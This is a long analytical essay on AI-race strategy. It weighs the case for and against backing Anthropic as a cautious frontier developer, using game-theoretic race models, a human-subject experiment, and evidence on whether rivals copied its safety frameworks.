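Campaigns against every developer may do the most harm to the developer most likely to listen. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport endorsed a call by the AI critic Gary Marcus to boycott the consumer products of Anthropic and OpenAI. The boycott would not target Google, Meta or xAI, and might send them customers. Companies could also learn from it that publishing their fears is bad for business.

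Yudkowsky's reasoning gives little support to a campaign against one company. He argues that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed, so he wants a law that applies to all of them. Other critics want to press Anthropic because it might respond. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* imagines a three-month pause, open to outside verification, and predicts enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives have said they would stop if the others did. That prediction conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that one company's withdrawal would change almost nothing. The post admits that its scenario is highly speculative.

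A second drawback of opposing every developer is that careful people may leave the companies that make the decisions. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that employees can influence hiring and hold leaders to their promises, and that a small committed group can affect what a company builds. However, it says a single employee is unlikely to be able to stop a release, because the leaders control the budgets. Yudkowsky and Soares are more dismissive of employees' influence, pointing out that banks employ security experts and still impose password rules that the rules' own author has disowned.

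The events of September 2026 give some support to both sides. Coxon's warning drew attention because he resigned, and it drew more because Hubinger and Marks backed parts of it while still employed at Anthropic. If every worried researcher had already refused to work for a developer, nobody inside could have backed it.

### If the ban fails

Critics of MIRI say it has no plan for a world without a treaty. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent?* argues that China's government would have to sign, and that this is probably no easier than getting Washington to destroy xAI. Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will for a treaty does not yet exist.

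MIRI does have partial answers. The draft treaty has a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical capacity to halt development, before they agree on whether to use it. That capacity would be useful even to people who doubt the danger. Barnett and Scher call an American national project extremely dangerous but still study how to make one marginally safer, because they think governments may pursue it anyway. This is lesser-evil reasoning, though they stop well short of endorsing the project. Yudkowsky is more dismissive of fallbacks and describes anything short of an effective treaty as "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

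Waiting also makes the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of better algorithms cutting the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft's limits would then let anyone train it without approval. Governments could lower the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. An oppose-all campaign that needs ten years to succeed may therefore win a treaty that no longer works.

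Campaigners go further and argue that a halt looks unlikely only as long as respected insiders keep saying so. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nations would not reject a ban "if they understand the threat". Politicians take cues from the people who build the technology, who justify building it by saying that politicians won't act. Coxon asked former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

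Insiders have changed their message. In their July letter, frontier employees appealed to the American government (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive signed it too, according to Clark. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The September calls for a slowdown were also aimed at governments (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

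No halt has followed, but this has been a weak test of the campaigners' claim. The July statement asked for an option to slow down, not a halt. An early count by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 1,095 signatures among about 26,000 staff, or 4 percent. A much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed. Amodei still calls stopping infeasible. If he and his counterparts plainly asked for a treaty, American politicians would find it harder to dismiss the idea as fringe. China's government has no obvious reason to follow their lead, so "only" in the campaigners' claim is probably too strong.

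## What a cautious entrant does to an AI race

Both sides of the dispute rely on assumptions about how rivals react when a cautious company joins the frontier. Nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without Anthropic, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. The rest is one online experiment and some educated guesses about what the company changed.

### A race in which safety costs speed

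*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and the outcome then depends only on that team's safety level. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

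A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, every team has the same enmity.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can still overtake it by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team. Losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*. The second team therefore accepts defeat as long as

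(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so in the original paper its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same payoffs and rule.

For example, suppose enmity is 0.8, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the second team's is 0.6. The lead is 0.4, so the leader's safety is 0.5. A newcomer with a capability of 0.8 then cuts the lead to 0.2. If the leader stayed at 0.5, the newcomer could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.1 it would get from losing. The leader therefore drops to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. The newcomer raises the risk just by being close behind, without winning or acting recklessly.

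Extra teams also raise the average risk when nobody knows in advance how capable each team will be. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.8, and enmity is again 0.8, the paper's formula gives an average risk of 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. That would count against a newcomer that publishes how good its models are. But in the later model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), public information is usually less risky than private information, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. The exception is a highly decisive race, where a small edge settles who wins.

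### A newcomer that minds losing less

Defenders of the lesser-evil argument think some developers would give up much more than others to avoid a disaster, so they reject the assumption that all teams value winning alike. In the model, developers willing to give up more have lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention the variant in which enmity differs between teams but don't solve it. The same comparison of payoffs still works. Each rival limits the leader's safety to the leader's lead over that rival divided by that rival's enmity, and the leader has to respect the lowest of these limits.

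A careful follower does less damage than an ordinary one. If the newcomer with a capability of 0.8 has an enmity of 0.4, its limit is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. The old second team already set that limit, so the leader's safety doesn't change. Another follower can't make the leader safer, because it can lower the limit but never raise it.

Suppose a careful newcomer arrives with a capability of 1.2, which puts it 0.2 ahead of the old leader. Its safety will be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, however little it minds losing, because the limit on its safety depends on the enmity of the team behind it. With a narrow lead and an eager pursuer, a careful company takes the same risks as a careless one. To make the world safer than before, the newcomer needs a lead of more than 0.4.

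| Invented case (existing teams at 1.0 and 0.6, enmity 0.8) | Winner's lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Ordinary newcomer at 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Careful newcomer at 0.8, enmity 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Newcomer at 1.2, any enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Newcomer at 1.6, any enmity | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Newcomer at 1.2 that pays half as much speed for safety | 0.2 | 0.67 | 33% |

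A careful newcomer might regret joining the race even if it wins. With an enmity of 0.4, it values its narrow victory at 0.25. If it had stayed out, the old leader would have won with a safety of 0.5, which the newcomer would have valued at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. A newcomer with an enmity of 0.8 would have valued staying out at only 0.10, so it would be glad it joined. In this model, the less a company cares about winning for its own sake, the larger the lead it needs to justify joining.

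The last row of the table shows a better defence of the careful developer, based on what it knows. If it has worked out how to be safe while giving up only half the usual speed, the same narrow lead allows a safety level of 0.67. If its rivals also learn the technique, they get faster too and the level falls to 0.5, which is still twice what the leader could reach without it. Someone who thinks Anthropic's safety research is unusually good can therefore accept the whole model and still want the company to be in the lead.

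Pledges to share the winnings can also help. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits. Suppose all the teams in the example pledge half of their winnings to causes that they would each value at 0.8. Losing then hurts less, so effective enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, and a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.45. In their design, the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so one careful company can't do this alone.

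The model leaves out the possibility that alignment is hard even without competition. In the model, a team with no rivals chooses complete safety and achieves it, so all the danger comes from haste. An alignment pessimist doesn't believe developers can achieve safety at any speed, and so would think the model overstates both the harm a newcomer does by narrowing the leader's lead and what the newcomer could gain from a long lead of its own. The model also ends once one team has won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, in which case a careful winner would protect nobody unless it could also restrain later developers.

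### What happens as developers multiply

In most newer models, more developers mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects building the technology to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different way and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

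This reasoning is close to the first premise of the lesser-evil argument, that someone will build dangerous AI anyway. In the models, every firm can be right about that and still contribute to a race that leaves them all worse off.

Gan (2026) quantifies the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out all of them. Each lab therefore gets all the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger.

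Gan sets the inputs so that three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule made all three choose the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent. Two racing labs would finish in about 28 months with a 53 percent risk, and four or five would finish in less than 15 months with an 81 percent risk.

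Gan took the starting assumptions of 75 percent and 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model produces the gap between two labs and three, but that gap also depends on the inputs. To isolate the effect of competition, Gan holds the industry's total danger at a given speed constant as labs join. If each new lab adds danger instead, labs may do less research in response, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

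A newcomer's effect on the race also depends on where it gets its resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, labs divide a fixed pool of resources, while in Gan's, each new lab adds its own computing power. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so they took talent from a rival, but much of its money probably came from investors who would not simply have given the same amount to OpenAI. A newcomer that only weakened the existing leader would speed up the field less than one that brought in new capital.

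A cautious entrant is not always harmful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters, because it offers a safer route to the technology and makes private competitors more careful. Unlike Anthropic, however, a public project designed to put safety first does not have to satisfy investors.

### Whether rivals respond to restraint

A careful company might make up for the competition it adds by persuading the others to slow down. UChicago Harris reports that, in the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. Making that commitment convincing is difficult.

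In Gan's model, rivals respond only slightly to one lab's caution. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of that drop comes from the cautious lab's own cut, not from its rivals' response. Each lab accounts for a third of the danger, so removing one lab's share would lower the risk to about 61 percent even if the others changed nothing. If the cautious lab slowed only slightly, its rivals might speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would earn anyway.

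Still, a fall of 18 percentage points is large. It fits badly with Yudkowsky's view that one company's withdrawal would change almost nothing, and with the defence that Anthropic may as well build because others will.

Better safety research also lowers risk in Gan's model, but the labs offset part of the gain by moving faster. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive for every lab, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if their pace stayed the same. Because the labs speed up in response, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases Gan tried, the faster pace cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. A company whose safety discoveries spread to its rivals would therefore still reduce risk, but by roughly a third less than if the labs kept to their original pace.

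In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about restraint. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

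Whether two firms race depends on how fast the danger grows. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, and the firms can sustain a pace that matches progress in safety. In between, either outcome is stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

In one middle case that Fudenberg and Koh work out, a leading firm earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once. It earns 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes, while the rival races throughout. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit from slowing down, but a company with even a modest concern for everyone else might accept it. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms take any account of the harm to society. This is probably the best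 theoretical support for having a careful company at the frontier, since such a company is more likely to slow down first and to keep an agreement to do so.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress also widens the range of conditions in which pacing is stable, whereas in Gan's model labs respond to it by speeding up. Gan assumes that each lab chooses one level of research and keeps to it, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms watch each other and react. Real companies do react, which favours the second approach, but there are more than two of them, and they disagree about the size of the risk. A rival that thinks the danger is small will race in conditions where both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would pace.

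Secrecy weakens a bargain to pace development, because a firm that can develop a model internally for a long time before anyone finds out can build a bigger lead by cheating. In the middle range of risk, pacing can survive only if the delay before detection is short enough. A careful company that opens itself to outside evaluators helps shorten that delay, provided its rivals do the same.

Earlier work gives less reason to think that caution spreads by example. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever behaviour is most successful. When the finish is near and ignoring safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, safe development is better for the group if cutting corners carries more than a 33 percent risk of a serious setback. But it becomes the usual behaviour only if the risk exceeds 78 percent. Between those figures, developers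 who cut corners do better, and the others copy them.

### An experiment with human players

Models of this kind assume that people respond to incentives in particular ways. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how 338 online participants behaved. In pairs, they played rival companies racing to develop a technology. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The player who got furthest won a prize. But each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback that would make them lose everything if they won. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

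The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not play significantly more safely than those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

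The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead made fewer Unsafe choices, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). These patterns came from a search after the main tests had failed, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

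If these patterns are real, a careful entrant's restraint might encourage rivals to be careful, since players who saw an opponent choose Safe tended to do so themselves. But if the entrant overtook its rivals, it might push them into taking risks to catch up. The experiment didn't vary the number of competitors, so it provides little evidence about the effect of entry itself. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI race could endanger everybody's lives.

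### Racing because the other side might

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Their argument is about countries, chiefly the United States, but much of it also applies to companies.

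In the payoffs that racers usually imagine, two sides get 3 each if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, they get 2 each. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower that last payoff to 1 because a race brings catastrophic risks of its own, from misaligned AI to preventive war. Even then, each side does better by racing, whatever the other has already decided. The case against racing therefore also needs the claim that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

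The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, but taken literally they make restraint the better choice if racing would raise the chance of the rival racing by more than 33 percentage points. One superpower might plausibly have that much influence over another. A single AI company with several rivals probably has less, although Altman and Musk did endorse Amodei's call for a slowdown. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a side should race if it is certain that its opponent will. They think such certainty is rarely justified, but supporters of a careful developer often write as if they were certain.

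They also object to relying on safety research to make a race safe. Much of that research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and the results are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a test goes badly. This is a serious problem for a company whose main advantage is supposed to be the quality of its testing.

### How far Anthropic sped things up

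None of these models includes Anthropic itself. Nobody has measured whether the company brought powerful AI closer, or by how much, so any answer is a matter of judgement.

In an online exchange in mid-2023, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months and led to two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared. The guess rested mainly on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and March 2023 respectively. The critic thought both would have come out later without Anthropic. At the time, hardly anyone else was close to OpenAI, and Google had yet to release a serious competitor, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relied on its existing products for longer. Instead, Anthropic released a model that could take in about 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, at once, and OpenAI had to find something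 impressive to release in response.

The critic expected the effect to grow, because earlier products attract investment and talent sooner and better models help researchers build the next ones. Three to five months might therefore be a minimum.

The other person in the exchange, who was ambivalent about careful companies joining the frontier, doubted most of this. They argued that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by as many months. The leading developers already had enough money to do research at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and attractive to investors if ChatGPT had come out later. A later ChatGPT would also have delayed politicians' attention, which has some value to anyone who hopes for regulation. And a burst of investment that was bound to happen eventually can't speed things up by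 more than the amount of time it came early.

The reply is persuasive about compounding, and it gives good reason to treat three to five months as a high guess for the effect of those two releases. It is less reassuring about Anthropic's founding. The same person was much more worried about acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and became less worried because the race had since begun in earnest. Anthropic started before then, in 2021, and one more competitor does the most damage when there are few others.

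The claim about ChatGPT also has a gap. Press reports seemed to imply that OpenAI had rushed out features it would otherwise have kept for GPT-4, but haste alone doesn't show that Anthropic was the reason. Without evidence of what OpenAI's managers feared and what they would have done otherwise, the estimate can't be much better than a guess.

A cautious entrant can affect the race through price and hiring as well as release dates. Competition over price pushes developers to make their models cheaper to run, which brings in more customers and so more money for chips and research. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, one developer slows down and the other speeds up. But a researcher who joins Anthropic because it seems responsible, and would otherwise have avoided the industry, adds to the total number of researchers in it. The critic mentioned the pressure on costs but put no figure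 on it, and there seems to be no good estimate of the effect of hiring either.

The argument that the capital and the rivals were already there is stronger now that the field is crowded. Google is at the frontier, and OpenAI would keep developing AI if Anthropic vanished. But the argument is also weaker, because Anthropic has become one of the leaders and has raised money in a record flotation. Some of that money would have gone to other AI companies, though it is hard to believe that all of it would. In the first model's terms, the distance between Anthropic and its nearest rival now helps to determine how careful either can be without losing the race.

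The timing of any acceleration matters as well as its size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. When safety researchers lost a few months in 2022, they lost time with fairly weak models. Gan's figures suggest that the same loss would be much worse later. In those figures, when all three labs halve their capability research, takeoff lasts about 22 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 66.

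Losing those four months instead raises the risk by about 14 percent of its value. In the moderate case of the earlier comparison, an increase of roughly that size made backing the careful developer no better than opposing everyone. Both sets of numbers are invented, so the match is a coincidence and gives only a sense of scale. Someone who backs Anthropic because it seems somewhat safer than its rivals should worry less about whether it hurried the release of ChatGPT than about whether it will make the world lose a few months once AI systems are doing most of the research.

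## Anthropic's stated reasons for building frontier models

Anthropic's founders knew that they were adding a competitor and thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. They and the company have since given several reasons, which people often treat as one. Some would justify no more than a research laboratory with its own large models, while others depend on the company being rich and near the frontier.

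### The departure from OpenAI

Dario Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he explained why he and his future co-founders left at the end of 2020. They had noticed how reliably models improved with more data and computing power, and concluded that the technology would matter enormously. They didn't think OpenAI's leaders were serious about building it well, although OpenAI had claimed at the start that it would.

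The founders were more diplomatic at first. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei said they had wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and its safety, training large models and doing safety research on them. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead of other organisations or stir up excitement, and that its models needed to be only "reasonably close to state of the art". Commercial products would come later. A 2021 press report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* traced the founders' split from OpenAI to disagreements about its direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. If that is right, the founders left partly because of how commercial money was changing OpenAI, which makes their later faith in commercial success more surprising.

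### Research, policy and China

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest version of the research argument. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety techniques work only on large models. One is constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how their techniques hold up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody needs to have one to prove it. Renting access to another developer's model isn't enough, because researchers need to look inside the model and retrain it.

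A safety team at OpenAI or Google DeepMind can do that too, so the argument also depends on the claim that such a team would get less support there than at Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and believed this.

It is also unclear how capable models need to be for safety research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He described today's models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He offers this as a reason for pacing development, but if researchers already have more than they can study, the research argument gives Anthropic little reason to train a more capable model next year.

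*Core views* also considers a pessimistic scenario in which alignment proves essentially unsolvable. Anthropic says its job would then be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that institutions can prevent dangerous AI. This could make the company valuable even to someone who wants a halt. But *Core views* also warns that this scenario might look like the most optimistic one until very powerful AI exists.

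Anthropic will probably struggle to prove that alignment is impossible, because it hasn't been able to settle the much simpler question of whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon. In a post on the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

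Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its own models would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but in February it judged that this had mostly not happened. This weakens the claim that building frontier models gives the company a useful voice in policy. Prospects for joint action have since improved. Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord had recommended steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

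Selling AI also makes a company's policy advice easier to dismiss. When Amodei argued for more regulation in 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia told Fortune (2025) that this was lobbying for "regulatory capture" (rules that protect established firms from competition), not a race to the top. An independent researcher would be harder to accuse of this, but might also have less access to policymakers.

The last claim is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei has argued that holding back would either deny people the benefits of AI or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering of the American frontier developers, and he called controls on chip exports "quite essential". Competition with authoritarian states is probably the weakest reason for Anthropic to exist, because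 OpenAI and Google would compete with China anyway and a think tank can campaign for export controls. It supports Anthropic in particular only if the company lengthens the American lead or makes the leading American developer more careful.

### How the race to the top should work

Anthropic's main answer to the charge that it made the race worse is that it also changes how rivals behave. In his November essay, Amodei described several ways this happens. Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. Anthropic also publishes detailed risk analyses, which should help the public oversee every developer. Amodei compares this influence to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

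In *Anthropic*, Matuschak found *Core views* unpersuasive because it didn't explain why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, or how the company's founders, funders and staff would resist their own incentives to speed up. The point about recruits answers the first objection quite well, because a rival's managers have a reason to pay attention if they want to hire people who care about safety, even if they don't care about it themselves. It doesn't address the incentives within Anthropic.

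The pressure also has a limit, since a rival will copy a practice only if losing recruits and customers would hurt it more than the practice would. Publishing a policy or funding a small research team should therefore spread easily, but a long delay to a product should not. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by Amodei's account, held it back for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which started a race. This suggests that restraint has to be public to set an example, though it wasn't a fair test of the race to the top because an unreleased model gives rivals little to imitate.

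Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. The leading company can do more to get others to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A company further back still has some influence, but less. He also says the race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version.

In principle, a company that wants to build superintelligence first has to win, whereas one that wants to set an example only has to stay close enough to compete for the same staff and customers, and could drop back at the end. The claim about authoritarian states also requires somebody other than those states to be first. In most years, though, both kinds of company would try to build better models than their rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin that the company was successfully walking a "thin line"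 between racing to win and prioritising safety. Outsiders could tell the two strategies apart only if Anthropic visibly gave up a competitive advantage, and Amodei says it has done this many times.

### Whether rivals copied the safety frameworks

The best-known example of the race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The RSP links what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Amodei says the other companies followed within a few months, though he adds that Anthropic sometimes follows them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

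The companies were also responding to the same outside pressures. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023, so Anthropic was the first to adopt another organization's proposal. Before the AI safety summit in Britain that November, leading companies were asked to outline their policies on responsible scaling. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Only 12 had published one by December 2025. California and the European Union have since put such frameworks into law or official codes, and OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit those requirements.

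Anthropic may have influenced these governments. Williams and Freund say the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and Europe. If an existing policy made it easier for officials to demand more such policies, Anthropic deserves some credit even for frameworks that its rivals wrote under government pressure. But METR, which doesn't build frontier models, deserves credit too. The episode suggests that a good idea needs at least one developer willing to try it first, but it doesn't show that this had to be a new developer.

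Rivals copied some parts of the RSP much more readily than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, the median was 18 percent and Cohere came last with 8 percent. A company that combined the best practice of all its peers would have scored 54 percent. No company came close to that, including Anthropic, which scored 10 percent for having an advisory committee, for instance, while OpenAI scored 90 percent.

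Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail an executive responsible for its safety policy. It was also the only one with a clear oversight body outside its board, and the only one to promise that its contracts wouldn't stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These practices constrain managers more than publishing a framework does, but they hadn't spread to other companies. The scores measure written promises rather than conduct, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement.

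The results also fit poorly with the idea that competition for recruits drives the copying. Google DeepMind and Meta both compete with Anthropic for researchers, but they scored 12 and 15 percent on governance, compared with 35 percent for OpenAI. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that presumably loses far fewer candidates to Anthropic, scored 38 percent.

### Whether methods and retreats spread

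Anthropic publishes its alignment methods, but rivals would have reasons to use some of them even if nobody cared about safety. Constitutional AI reduces the need for human feedback, which is expensive. *Core views* acknowledges that alignment techniques often have economic value. A rival that adopts one may be doing so only to save money, and the savings may help it build more capable models sooner.

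Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a better test. Amodei says that Anthropic funded this research for about four years when it had no commercial value, and published all of it. Any rivals that invested in it during those years had some motive other than profit, perhaps including Anthropic's example. But the field is older than the company. Some of Anthropic's staff had found interpretable components in vision models before they joined, and might have continued that work elsewhere. So Anthropic can take credit for the extra research it funded, but not for everything its researchers inspired.

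In May 2025 Anthropic began using automated filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Filters cost money and sometimes annoy legitimate users, so companies have less commercial reason to copy them. However, OpenAI had its own reason to act. METR reports that OpenAI had found in tests that one of its products was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

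Developers have also weakened their policies, and OpenAI did so before Anthropic. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, meaning models given further training for a particular use. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he welcomed the update overall. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause.

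An earlier change by Anthropic may have had more influence. The first RSP let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, dated October 2024 in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers were measuring risk relative to their competitors by the end of 2025. Those developers could have taken the idea from Anthropic, but any company that feared falling behind would want such a clause.

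Williams and Freund worried that rivals would treat Anthropic's 2026 retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Three months later, OpenAI still called its *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, which is mildly reassuring. California law may also discourage retreats, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's new policy commits it to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable, so competitors can now raise Anthropic's standards too.

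In September 2026, Altman and Musk agreed with a proposal for a slowdown that Amodei had made in an essay that month. Their agreement is limited evidence for the race to the top, because OpenAI was already discussing the subject. In mid-August, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies, recorded that OpenAI's safety page had begun to feature an August article on pacing model development. Amodei may have persuaded Altman to endorse a slowdown publicly, but he didn't introduce OpenAI to the idea.

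### Telling influence from parallel development

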